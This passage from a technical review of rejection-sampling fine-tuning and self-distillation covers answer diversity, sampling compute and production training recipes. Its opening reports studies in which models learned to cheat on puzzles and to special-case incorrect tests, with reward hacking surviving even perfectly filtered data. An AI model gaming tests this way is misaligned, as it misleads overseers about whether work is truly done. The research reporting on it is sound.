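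Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on the puzzle with GRPO alone, and two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on the filtered solutions before running GRPO. These models almost never cheated at the start of GRPO, but cheating rates in Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B later peaked at 80% to 90%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. The solutions came from another model, so this was distillation, not RFT. But the same filter would pass a model's own exploits just as easily, and many training pipelines run RFT before reinforcement learning.

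Even a filter that makes no errors can leave traces of the behavior it is meant to remove. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming tasks with one incorrect test each, so the model could pass every test only by special-casing. They used a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests by any means, and 28% of its solutions special-cased. They removed all of these solutions, checked the remaining data by hand, and fine-tuned the model on 146 solutions without special-casing.

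The result depended on the prompt used in training. Training with the original system prompt made the model special-case less often, as one would expect. But training without it made the model special-case more often than before, even though the training data contained only honest solutions. About a third of the reasoning in those solutions stated an intention to pass the tests, and the model learned to reason that way unprompted. However, GPT-4.1, which special-cased often to begin with, did so less after training on the same data.

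This experiment is mildly reassuring about ordinary RFT, which samples and trains on the same prompt. It is more worrying for methods that remove a hint from the prompt before training, including STaR's rationalization.

### Variety among correct answers

Of the policies that always pass the check, the one closest to the starting model keeps that model's proportions among correct answers. In principle, then, neither RFT nor reinforcement learning has to make a model less varied, although gradient steps don't lead exactly to that policy.

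Suppose the model has a separate adjustable score for each answer to the pencil problem. The gradient of the acceptance rate p with respect to the score of a correct answer y is

π(y)(1 − p).

The division method has a probability of 15% and the proportion method 1%, so division receives an update fifteen times as large. A single step of size 10 raises the ratio of their probabilities from 15:1 to about 43:1. REINFORCE and RFT with fresh samples both increase the ratio in this way. Fitting a very large stored set of accepted answers exactly would instead restore the 15:1 ratio, so single-round RFT could in theory preserve more variety.

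Random sampling makes the narrowing worse. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) simulated GRPO with three correct tokens that started equally likely. Random differences in how often each was sampled grew until one token dominated, while the total probability of a correct answer stayed high. Once an answer is so rare that most batches don't contain it, it receives almost no gradient and can't recover.

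Chaudhry measured pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, on 100 of the counting problems. The starting model solved 98.0%, the single-round RFT models 94.0% to 96.3%, and the GRPO models 95.7% to 96.7%. Training may have slightly reduced the variety of the models' answers, but differences of a few problems in 100 are too small to rank the methods. At eight attempts GRPO was still ahead, solving 87% to 93% against 83% to 85% for RFT.

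#### Self-distillation from sampled demonstrations

Giving the teacher a hint can reduce the diversity of a model's outputs more than filtering the model's samples does. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (ICML 2026), Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville studied the form of SDPO in which the teacher's prompt contains one of the student's own successful answers. They trained two models on multiple-choice science questions in four subjects.

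| Model and method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Self-distillation did better than GRPO on a single attempt, especially with Olmo, but gained only about 6 points from 15 more attempts, while GRPO gained 12 and 22 points. Some of GRPO's extra gain may be luck, since a model that varies its answers will sometimes pick the right choice by chance.

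Their other task is harder to solve by luck. A model must find a path through a graph from a central point to a target, along one of several chains of words, such as names of birds or fruits. During training, some valid routes are shorter than others. In one test, Nicolicioiu and colleagues cut a link in the chains leading to one of the two targets, so a model that had learned only the easy routes would fail. Models trained with self-distillation solved almost none of these problems. They also used the fewest kinds of route when all were open.

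They trace the loss to how the teacher scores answers. In their theory, the best policy under this training is the starting policy multiplied by a factor that grows with how much the demonstrations raise an answer's probability. Most demonstrations use the most common correct method, and a demonstration mainly raises the probability of answers that resemble it.

On the pencil problem, 60% of the correct answers use division and 4% use a proportion. If seeing a method triples its probability relative to the others, the best policy raises the ratio of division to proportion answers by a factor of 3^(0.60 − 0.04), or 1.85, from 15:1 to about 28:1. The theory assumes a frozen teacher, but in practice the teacher is updated along with the student, so the next demonstrations come from a model whose answers are already less varied.

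Nicolicioiu and colleagues could not solve the problem by supplying demonstrations from outside, even deliberately varied ones, or by averaging three teachers with different demonstrations. They did not test RFT or hints that contain error messages, though such hints may behave differently. The filtered distribution has no term that favours answers that resemble each other, so RFT should avoid this extra tilt, but it can still narrow a model for the reasons above.

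### Reliable solutions and new ones

Single-attempt accuracy can rise because a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve, or because it learns to solve problems on which even many attempts used to fail. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raises the 5% to 50% is a large practical gain, but the model could already find the solution.

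On the counting task, GRPO raised sampled accuracy from 42.5% to as much as 77.1% but didn't solve more problems in 64 attempts. The starting model missed only two problems in 100, which left little room for improvement on that measure. On the MATH problems in *TMS*, where there was more room to improve, GRPO did raise pass@100.

Reliability on a single attempt is valuable because it removes the need to choose among several. Yue and Qu's geometry model found the correct number within 16 attempts on 68.9% of problems, but on only 24.2% with a single attempt. A weighted vote using a trained verifier got just 38.0% right.

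RFT can train only on problems that the model already solves occasionally, and if training makes the model's outputs less varied, the next round will produce fewer new successes. It can still reach new problems when learning to solve some makes others easier. Zelikman and colleagues saw this when training GPT-J to add numbers. The model started below 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones. Without hints, accuracy on each length stayed low until the model had mastered the previous length, and then rose. With hints, the model learned several lengths at once, and after longer sums were added to training, it also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never trained on.

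## What drawing many samples costs

In RFT, the model generates many answers but is trained on only some of them. Drawing new answers during training, which protected earlier abilities in the language-model experiments, repeats this generation step. The compute needed depends mainly on how often answers pass the filter and how long they are.

### Counting operations

Generating one token with a model of N parameters takes about 2N arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N, because computing the gradient adds roughly twice the work of the forward pass. Both figures exclude the work of processing the prompt and the extra computation that attention requires on long texts.

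If a share p of the answers passes and the average answer has W tokens, it takes 2NW/p operations to generate one kept answer. Training on that answer for E epochs takes 6NWE. Dividing one by the other gives

generation cost / training cost = 1 / (3pE).

With two epochs, the costs are equal at p = 1/6, and generation costs more at any lower rate.

Suppose a trainer uses a model with 7 billion parameters to generate 64 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and each answer is 1,000 tokens long. Generating these 640 million tokens takes 14 billion operations per token, or about 9.0 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the trainer keeps four answers per prompt and trains on them for two epochs, training covers 80 million tokens at 42 billion operations per token, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Generation therefore takes 2.7 times as many operations as training.

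The formula gives the same ratio if p is the share of answers kept, here 4/64, but the share that passed may be much higher. If 16 of the 64 answers were correct, the trainer discarded 12 correct answers per prompt.

SFT on the same amount of ready-made text would need only the 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, so RFT takes 3.7 times as much compute as SFT in this example. The hinted teacher of Shenfeld and colleagues takes about 2.5 times as much as SFT. Scoring all the RFT answers with a reward model of the same size would add 9.0 × 10¹⁸ operations.

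### Why generation is slower than its operation count

During training, a GPU can process all of an answer's tokens at once because the text already exists, but during generation it has to produce them one at a time and read the whole model from memory at each step. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation speed.

A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An Nvidia A100 GPU reads about 2 terabytes a second, so it needs 7 milliseconds to read the model for each token, but only about 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Generating more than a hundred answers in parallel uses most of the idle arithmetic capacity, because the GPU reads the model once per step for all of them. This doesn't speed up any single answer, so an answer of 16,000 tokens still takes nearly two minutes at best.

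Answers also differ greatly in length. In a test on three datasets, *APRIL* (2025) found that more than half of the answers ended within a few thousand tokens, while the longest came close to the limit of 32,768. As the short answers finish, the GPU reads the same 14 gigabytes for fewer and fewer answers. *Beat the long tail* (2025) shows the number of answers in progress dropping sharply after about 100 tokens in one typical run. In the runs that *BatchGen* (2026) traced, the last eight or fewer answers, each over 40,000 tokens long, took 30% to 80% of the generation time. During that time, there were at least two GPUs for each unfinished answer.

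Most of the recent timings come from reinforcement learning, where each update can start only after the whole batch has been generated. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured training runs for a mathematics model and a code model, and *TAILROLL* (2026) timed Qwen3 14B on competition mathematics.

| Source | Length limit, in tokens | Share of training time spent generating |
|---|---|---|
| *BatchGen* | Not given | 60–80% |
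| *TAILROLL* | 16,000 | 62% |
| *History Rhymes*, code | 16,000 | 84% |
| *History Rhymes*, mathematics | 16,000 | 91% |
| *History Rhymes*, longer answers | 32,000 or more | Over 95% |

The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements that put generation's share of the time at roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. If the model trains once on every answer, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations (2N out of 8N). A 70% share of the time then means that an operation takes about seven times as long in generation as in training, and a 90% share means that it takes 27 times as long.

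The share can also grow during a run. In *History Rhymes*, the average answer lengthened from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps, so a sample near the end took about ten times as much compute to generate as one near the start. Single-round RFT avoids this growth because the starting model generates all the answers.

Tasks that require actions also add time spent waiting for tools to run. *Heddle* (2026) profiled agents that write code and run tools, and found that the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median one. Tool running times were as uneven as answer lengths. Checking an answer can cause similar delays. Comparing two numbers takes almost no time, but running a program's tests can take longer than writing the program.

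Engineers can recover some of the lost time. *TAILROLL* ends some of the longest answers early and speeds up the rest. With a 16,000-token limit, this cut generation from 1,946 to 1,287 seconds per step and the whole step from 3,135 to 2,447 seconds. Speculative decoding, which *Beat the long tail* adapts to training, uses the idle capacity to check several guessed tokens at once. Its exact form leaves the model's distribution unchanged, so the samples remain on-policy.

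Ending answers early changes the data, because an unfinished answer cannot pass a checker. If the model writes longer answers to hard problems, early stopping removes a larger share of the correct solutions to those problems. *TAILROLL* reports a comparable final reward but doesn't report how well the model kept other abilities.

### A hundred samples per question

Yuan and colleagues published one of the few full accounts of the compute used for RFT itself. They drew 100 samples for each of the 7,473 questions in the GSM8K training set. Sampling with the 7B model took 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about eight times as many as SFT on the reference solutions. The rule of 2N operations per token gives the same figure for 747,300 answers of about 130 tokens.

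Sampling took 10 GPU-hours and SFT took 0.6, a ratio of about 17. Each operation therefore took about twice as long in generation as in training. This slowdown is much smaller than in the recent reinforcement-learning runs, probably because the answers were short and no update had to wait for them. If we apply the two slowdowns to the worked example, generation would take between 5 and 19 times as long as training.

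The GPU-hours for larger models are less reliable. Yuan and colleagues list about 100 hours of sampling for both the 13B and the 33B model, although the 33B model needed 2.7 times as many operations. They list 4,300 hours for the 65B model, which needed only twice as many operations as the 33B model. The 33B figure is probably an error. Yuan and colleagues did not report results for RFT on the 65B model's own samples.

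The 100 samples produced few different solutions. The table shows results for LLaMA 7B. Two solutions count as different if their lists of equations differ.

| Samples per question | Different solutions per question | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 1 | 35.9% |
| 1 | 1.17 | 37.6% |
| 3 | 1.44 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 1.74 | 39.5% |
| 12 | 2.20 | 41.6% |
| 25 | 2.93 | 40.9% |
| 50 | 3.94 | 40.7% |
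| 100 | 5.25 | 41.7% |

These counts appear to include the reference solution, since one sample cannot supply 1.17 solutions. If so, the first 12 samples added 1.2 new solutions, or one for every ten samples. The last 50 samples added 1.31, or about one for every 38.

About 53 of the 100 samples were correct, so each correct answer took about two draws. Removing duplicates raised this to 24 draws per distinct solution. If the trainer wants variety, the acceptance rate can therefore make RFT seem to need far fewer samples than it does.

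For LLaMA 7B, nearly all of the accuracy gain came from the first 12 samples. On average across the four 7B and 13B models, 12 samples gave about three quarters of the gain from 100 samples and required an eighth as much generation.

Removing duplicates reduces training time but not the time spent generating samples. Without deduplication, the training set had about 400,000 examples instead of 47,000, and accuracy was lower in three of the four models.

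A better model doesn't necessarily produce more varied solutions. The 33B model answered correctly 89 times in 100 but gave only 2.78 different solutions per question, and RFT left its accuracy unchanged at about 54.5%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized the reference solutions. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 increased the number of different solutions to 4.77 per question, still fewer than the smaller models gave at 0.7.

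### Easy prompts take over

If each draw is accepted independently with probability p, k draws per prompt produce kp accepted answers on average, and the chance of getting none is (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 0.01, 64 draws have a 53% chance of producing no accepted answer. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 draws.

Suppose half the prompts in the worked example have p = 0.5 and the other half p = 0.01. An easy prompt yields 32 correct answers on average and a hard one 0.64, so the easy half supplies 98% of the accepted answers. Keeping at most four correct answers per prompt reduces the imbalance, but prompts with no correct answers still add nothing to the training data.

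*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this skew in MetaMathQA, a public dataset built by rejection sampling from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had answered every problem in the MATH training set the same number of times. For 51.1% of the problems in the hardest of five levels, none of the answers was correct. That level has the most problems but supplied only 10.5% of the accepted answers.

Yields can be low even in recent systems. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, trained models to rank candidate videos for a user, with each video shown only as a short code. An answer passed if it ranked the one video the user was known to have watched or liked first. They drew eight answers to each of 6,000 prompts and kept the first that passed. The 1.7B model produced a usable answer for 32% of the prompts, or one kept answer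 per 25 draws, and the 8B model did no better.

| Candidates to rank | Prompts with a kept answer (1.7B) | Expected from eight random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 57% |
| 20 | 41% | 34% |
| 30 | 34% | 24% |
| 50 | 23% | 15% |
| 100 | 13% | 8% |

The last column is a rough comparison, because a model's answers are neither random nor independent. Even so, the small gap suggests that many of the kept answers were lucky guesses, and drawing more samples would have added more of them. RFT did not improve the 1.7B model, and it worsened the 8B model's ranking score from 0.237 to 0.211.

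GRPO used the same prompts and also trained on 48,000 samples, but it drew those samples from the model as it trained, and it raised the 8B model's score to 0.277. Its reward gave partial credit for ranking the right video second to fifth. When Tang and colleagues rewarded only first place, GRPO scored 0.232, no better than the SFT model it started from. The all-or-nothing test therefore wasted information under both methods.

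### Stopping early and moving the draws

The simplest remedy is to stop sampling a prompt once it has enough correct answers. Getting m correct answers takes m/p draws on average. With p = 0.5, four correct answers take about 8 draws, so a fixed budget of 64 wastes about 56. In the half-easy, half-hard example, giving those 56 draws to the hard prompts would raise the budget for each from 64 to 120 without increasing the total number of draws. The chance that a hard prompt yields no correct answers would fall from 53% to 30%.

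Stopping after a set number of successes doesn't bias the accepted answers if the trainer takes them in the order their sampling began. Taking the first four to finish would favour short answers, which finish sooner. The training data would then differ from the model's own distribution of correct answers, which the closeness theorem describes.

#### DART-Math

Tong and colleagues used the same idea to correct the skew in two ways. Their "Uniform" rule samples each problem until it has 40 correct answers. Their "Prop2Diff" rule collects correct answers in proportion to each problem's failure rate, up to 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for every easy problem. Both rules cap the number of draws because the model can't solve some problems and others have a wrong answer key.

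That maximum largely determines how much sampling is needed. To build a dataset of 585,000 answers with at least 90% of the problems reaching their target, the Uniform rule needed a limit of about 2,000 draws per problem and 5 million draws in total. Prop2Diff needed a limit of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million draws. Tong and colleagues reached their targets on over 95% of the problems with about 150 million draws, which took 160 days of A100 time. At the sampling speed they report, 15 million draws would have taken about 18 days. They concede that reaching the targets on 85% or 90% of the problems might have been nearly as good.

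They compared the results with ordinary rejection sampling that kept about the same number of answers.

| Model trained | Equal draws | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two weaker models gained 3 to 4.5 points in average accuracy on six mathematics tests, and the two stronger ones gained about 1 point or less. The datasets compared were the same size, but the new rules used far more sampling. The results are therefore evidence that the new mix of problems is better, but they don't show that the extra sampling was the best use of the computation.

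It might be possible to reduce generation by drawing fewer samples for easy problems. When the training set was small, ensuring that each easy problem had one correct answer raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points. Adding one answer for each hard problem barely helped on MATH, which suggests that hard problems need many examples.

All the answers came from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a model specialized in mathematics, so most of this was filtered distillation from another model. Even DeepSeekMath 7B was trained on answers from a more heavily trained model in the same family. Tong and colleagues defend generating so many samples by noting that many people can reuse a public dataset. That argument does not apply to self-distillation, where the samples suit one model and become outdated as it trains.

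#### Reducing noise in the gradient

Yao and colleagues divide a fixed budget so as to make the training gradient as precise as possible. If prompt i receives nᵢ draws, about pᵢnᵢ answers pass. The noise that the prompt adds to the gradient is then at most about

Gᵢ² / (pᵢnᵢ),

where Gᵢ is the typical size of the gradient from one accepted answer. Minimizing the sum over prompts for a fixed total gives nᵢ proportional to Gᵢ / √pᵢ. A prompt with a quarter of the acceptance rate gets twice the draws.

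This rule would still allocate many draws to prompts that the model almost never solves. The GVM-RAFT method therefore replaces √p with √(p + 0.001/p). The table shows how many draws each rule allocates to a prompt relative to one with p = 0.5, ignoring limits and assuming equal gradient sizes.

| Acceptance rate | DART-Math, Uniform | DART-Math, Prop2Diff | 1/√p | GVM-RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
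| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 9 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 99 | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 999 | 22 | 0.7 |

GVM-RAFT draws the most samples for prompts with an acceptance rate of about 3%, and fewer for prompts with lower rates. In the theory behind it, each prompt has the same weight in the update however many samples it receives, so the allocation changes only the noise in the update. DART-Math, by contrast, is designed to change how much the model trains on hard problems.

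Because p and G are unknown in advance, GVM-RAFT estimates them from a pilot sample and updates the allocation about every ten training steps. If every pilot draw for a prompt fails, the method treats the prompt as unsolvable. For a prompt with p = 0.01, the chance of this is 92% with eight draws and 72% with 32. Consistent with this, Yao and colleagues found that larger pilots shifted the budget towards harder prompts.

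They report that training needed two to four times fewer updates to reach the same accuracy, but their sample count leaves out the pilot draws. With eight pilot and eight main draws per prompt, the pilot doubles the sampling and could cancel a twofold saving in updates. With the new allocation, average accuracy on five tests rose from 36.4% to 39.6% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but stayed at 49.1% on the 7B version.

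### Sampling from a smaller model

A trainer can also have a smaller model write the answers. Since each token takes 2N operations, a model with a third of the parameters can write three times as many answers with the same compute. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, tested this with two open models from Google, Gemma2 9B and 27B. For each problem, they drew either one answer from the large model and three from the small one, or ten from the large model and thirty from the small one.

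On MATH, the small model solved 11% more of the problems at the lower budget and 6% more at the higher one. It also produced about twice as many different correct solutions per problem. But in a manual check, the share of its answers that were right despite wrong reasoning was 7 percentage points higher.

The 27B model was more accurate on MATH after training on the small model's answers than after training on its own, by 5.8% in relative terms at the lower budget and 4.3% at the larger one. The models trained on the small model's answers didn't show more faulty reasoning when a judge model graded them.

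The 9B model likewise did better with its own answers than with those of the 27B model. Singh and colleagues found the opposite with PaLM 2, where a small model learned more from a larger one's solutions, but they gave the larger model a bigger computing budget. When Bansal and colleagues drew equal numbers of answers from both models, the larger model's answers were better in their experiments too.

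Yuan and colleagues had seen something similar with the 33B model that gained nothing from its own samples. They pooled samples from two 7B and two 13B models, which took about as much compute to generate as 100 samples per question from the 33B model. The pool contained 12.8 different solutions per question, and training on it raised the 33B model's accuracy to 56.5%.

The saving depends on a reliable filter. When Bansal and colleagues worked without an answer key, they either kept every answer or asked a language model to judge them. In both cases, the 27B model's answers were slightly better for training. An unreliable filter also lets through more wrong answers when three times as many are drawn.

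Training on samples from a smaller model is no longer self-distillation, and neither study measured how this affects the larger model's other abilities. The larger model would have found its own answers more predictable than the smaller model's. Using a model from the same family may not prevent forgetting. In the SFT runs of Chen and colleagues, the answers that caused heavy forgetting came from a larger Llama model, and several of the students were also Llama models. A smaller model from the same family could be a safer source than a larger one, but this is a guess until someone tests retention.

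### Sampling once, each epoch or each step

Drawing a given number of answers takes the same number of operations whether the trainer uses one batch or hundreds, but the hardware sits idle for different amounts of time.

In the worked example with 640,000 answers, suppose most GPUs sit idle for the last minute of each batch while the last answers finish. A minute is about how long a 7B model needs to write 8,000 tokens on one A100.

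| When the model samples | Number of batches | Idle time | Weights sent to each sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 1 | 1 minute | 14 gigabytes |
| Each epoch, for four epochs | 4 | 4 minutes | 56 gigabytes |
| Each step, 1,024 answers at a time | 625 | 10.4 hours | 8.8 terabytes |

At the speed Yuan and colleagues measured in 2023, eight A100s would generate all the answers in about eight hours, so ten hours of waiting would more than double the time. Current software generates answers faster, so the waiting would take up a larger share of the total. Sending the weights adds much less time, about three minutes for all 625 transfers over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second.

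Several methods shorten the wait by training on answers from slightly older versions of the model. Xiong and colleagues sample 4,096 answers at a time and make more than one update with each batch. *APRIL* sets unfinished answers aside and completes them in a later step, so an older version of the model writes the beginning of each one. A sampler can also start on the next batch while the trainer is using the current one.

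A short lag is probably tolerable, since resampling once per epoch was enough to keep forgetting mild in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Sampling at every step may therefore add little retention, despite its idle time.

Redrawing the answers each epoch increases the total number of samples if each round is as large as the first. The table compares this with reusing one set for two epochs, keeping every accepted answer. It gives generation compute as a multiple of training compute.

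| Acceptance rate | Generation, one set | Generation, new set each epoch | Increase in total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 22% |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 77% |
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 94% |

The increase is modest when the model already succeeds often, and approaches a doubling when it rarely succeeds. The true increase is usually somewhat smaller than this, because the acceptance rate rises as the model learns. A trainer could avoid the increase by splitting the original budget between the rounds, as Chaudhry did in the counting task, but it is unknown whether smaller rounds protect other abilities as well as full ones.

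### Which savings have a retention test

Researchers have tested most of these savings only for accuracy on the task being trained or on similar tasks.

| Saving | What it changes in the training data | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer draws, or removal of duplicates | Variety of solutions | Accuracy in mathematics |
| DART-Math | Share of hard problems | Accuracy in mathematics |
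| GVM-RAFT | Noise in the gradient | Accuracy in mathematics |
| Smaller model as sampler | Source of the text | Accuracy, mostly in mathematics |
| Ending long answers early | Share of long answers | Reward on the training task |
| Sampling each epoch instead of each step | Age of the answers | Accuracy and retention |
| Hinted teacher instead of a filter | Targets for each token | Accuracy and retention |

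Exact speculative decoding and stopping after a set number of successes save compute and hardly need testing for their effect on retention. Neither changes the distribution of each prompt's accepted answers, so any effect would have to come from the number of answers per prompt.

Shifting samples towards hard prompts is riskier for the model's prior capabilities. A model has to move further from its starting point to solve a problem it usually fails, and DART-Math trains it on many more answers to such problems. But the model also has more to learn from hard problems, so it might need fewer updates to reach the same accuracy. Comparing models trained with and without this shift, at equal accuracy in mathematics, on tests outside mathematics would show which effect is larger.

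## How production models have used the method

Developers of large models have used RFT since at least 2023, with far more data than any of the controlled experiments. Their technical reports describe the order of the training stages, the dataset sizes and the reasons for these choices. The reports are weaker evidence about cause, because developers usually change the data, reward model and training settings together and rarely remove one stage at a time to test its effect. Reports that do mention such tests often omit the numbers.

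### Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Three reports describe the method's early use: Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per prompt | Not given | Usually 10 to 30 | "Multiple" |
| Filter | Best reward-model score | Best reward-model score, then quality checks | Correct answer, then readability rules |
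| Model sampled | Latest 70B chat model | Best model from the previous round, or the best at that skill | Checkpoint from the first reinforcement-learning stage |
| Weights trained | Apparently the base model | Pre-trained model | Pre-trained model |
| Other data | Best samples from all earlier rounds, from the fourth version on | Synthetic data for particular skills, some human-written text | About 200,000 examples unrelated to reasoning |

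Meta trained five successive versions of the Llama 2 chat model. It used only RFT until the fourth version, then added PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method. Only the 70B model generated samples, and the smaller models trained on its answers, so for them the method was ordinary distillation rather than self-distillation.

The third version trained only on samples from the second and was worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds and reports, without giving figures, that this fixed the problem. A remark about sampling temperature suggests that each version started again from the base model. If so, earlier chat training could affect a new version only through the dataset, and the third version may have rhymed badly because its dataset contained too few good rhymes, not because training had damaged its weights. The benefit of adding older samples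 therefore need not contradict the finding that fresh samples protect a model.

Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, it fine-tuned the pre-trained model on selected answers and other data, then applied direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. To select the answers, Meta generated 10 to 30 for each prompt and kept one, discarding 90% to 97% of them. It more than doubled the sampling speed with software that manages memory better and lets all the answers to a prompt reuse the stored computation for that prompt.

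In programming, Meta's 8B and 70B Llama 3 models improved a lot when they trained on a larger model's answers, but the 405B model gained nothing from its own and sometimes got worse. This fits the mathematics, since a model's own unfiltered samples contain, on average, nothing new for it to learn. Meta then had the model write tests for its programs, ran the tests, and returned any errors so that the model could try again. About a fifth of the solutions failed at first and passed after correction. Meta trained on only the dialogues that passed every check, about a million in all.

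Meta applied a stricter filter to other programming answers, keeping only those that earlier versions of Llama 3 gave full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many of the hard prompts. Meta recovered the loss by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

#### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO alone. It reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the pre-trained model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand rewritten R1-Zero solutions, then ran reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then sampled answers from the resulting model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared answers with the reference when no simple rule could check them.

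DeepSeek then fine-tuned the pre-trained model on these answers and the 200,000 other examples, and finished with a second stage of reinforcement learning. The table compares the model that wrote the answers, the model trained on the mixture, and the final R1.

| Test | Writer of the answers | Trained on the mixture | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
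| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

The student matched or beat its teacher at reasoning. It scored a few points lower on facts and Chinese exams, but the last stage restored those points. Because the student never had the teacher's weights, a lower score means that the data did not transfer some of what the teacher could do, not that the student forgot it in the usual sense.

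Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 of the project's 147,000 GPU-hours, or 3.4%. Sampling took little compute compared with reinforcement learning, probably in part because the first stage had already made correct answers common. Lambert notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed much the same recipe.

### Why the mixtures hide the cause

The R1 data total about 4.3 billion tokens. General examples make up 22% of the data by count but only 6% by tokens, because they are short. Llama 3's mixture was broader: 53% general English, 21% reasoning and tool use, 15% code, 8% exam-like questions, 3% multilingual text and 0.1% long documents. Meta reports that 18.8% of the multilingual text came from rejection sampling, 44.2% from existing language datasets, 34.6% from translated reasoning data and 2.4% from human writers.

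A model trained on such a mixture may still do well on general knowledge because training on its own answers changed the weights very little. The general data may also have rehearsed the old abilities directly, which would protect them even if the other answers came from another source. Replay alone can be enough to do this, as it was in the small network of Kumar and colleagues.

Separating the effect of the model's own answers from that of the general data would take at least two more training runs, one on the model's own answers without the general data and one on another model's answers with the same general data. None of the three reports includes these runs, so none can show that self-generated answers preserved prior capabilities.

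In the kind of RFT these reports describe, the model that generates the answers has had much more training than the weights fine-tuned on them. The closest controlled experiment is therefore Zhang and colleagues' jigsaw study, where forgetting was mild, rather than Chen and colleagues' single-round RFT, where it was often heavy.

### MAI-Thinking-1, step by step

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is that year's fullest account of a production model using the method. The model it describes has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI trained it without distilling from other companies' models and took the reasoning examples from the model's own reinforcement learning.

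1. Reinforcement learning starts from a mid-trained checkpoint, which has finished pre-training and a further phase heavy in mathematics, science and code. The model writes 16 answers to a problem. If between 5% and 80% succeed, it goes on to a full group of 128, and the problem counts for training only if 10% to 80% of those succeed.
2. Microsoft AI collects the answers written during this run and keeps successful ones. It can also remove answers that exploit the reward.
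3. It fine-tunes a mid-trained checkpoint on about a million of them.
4. Reinforcement learning resumes from the new model, and the cycle repeats when needed.
5. Three specialists come out of this process, for science and competitive programming, for software and tool use, and for helpfulness and safety. Fine-tuning on filtered answers from all three merges them into one model.
6. A short final stage of reinforcement learning improves safety and style and reduces unnecessary refusals.

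The fine-tuning in step 3 mostly transfers what one run has learned into fresh weights. Early runs sometimes collapsed because small numerical errors built up, and going back to an earlier checkpoint often failed because the damage had begun long before it became visible. Training a clean checkpoint on the saved answers avoided this problem. The same method also carried progress over to newer base models.

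It also needed no extra sampling, since reinforcement learning had already produced the answers. In the largest run, 4,096 of the 4,864 GPUs only generated text. The 16-answer test limits wasted generation but also removes hard problems. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that all 16 attempts fail and the problem is dropped.

#### Which answers worked best

Microsoft AI compared several ways of choosing the answers but describes the results only in words. About a million answers were enough to match the teacher. Adding many more helped little and risked narrowing the model's outputs, which would leave less room for improvement through later reinforcement learning. For the same number of tokens, adding prompts helped more than adding answers per prompt, and choosing answers at random worked better than choosing the shortest.

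Answers from very early checkpoints made the new model noticeably worse, and it took many steps of reinforcement learning to recover. Answers from the final checkpoint alone also gave weaker results once reinforcement learning resumed. Answers from a range of strong checkpoints worked best, and Microsoft AI suggests that their greater variety helped the model explore. The test measured progress on the task but not retention of prior capabilities.

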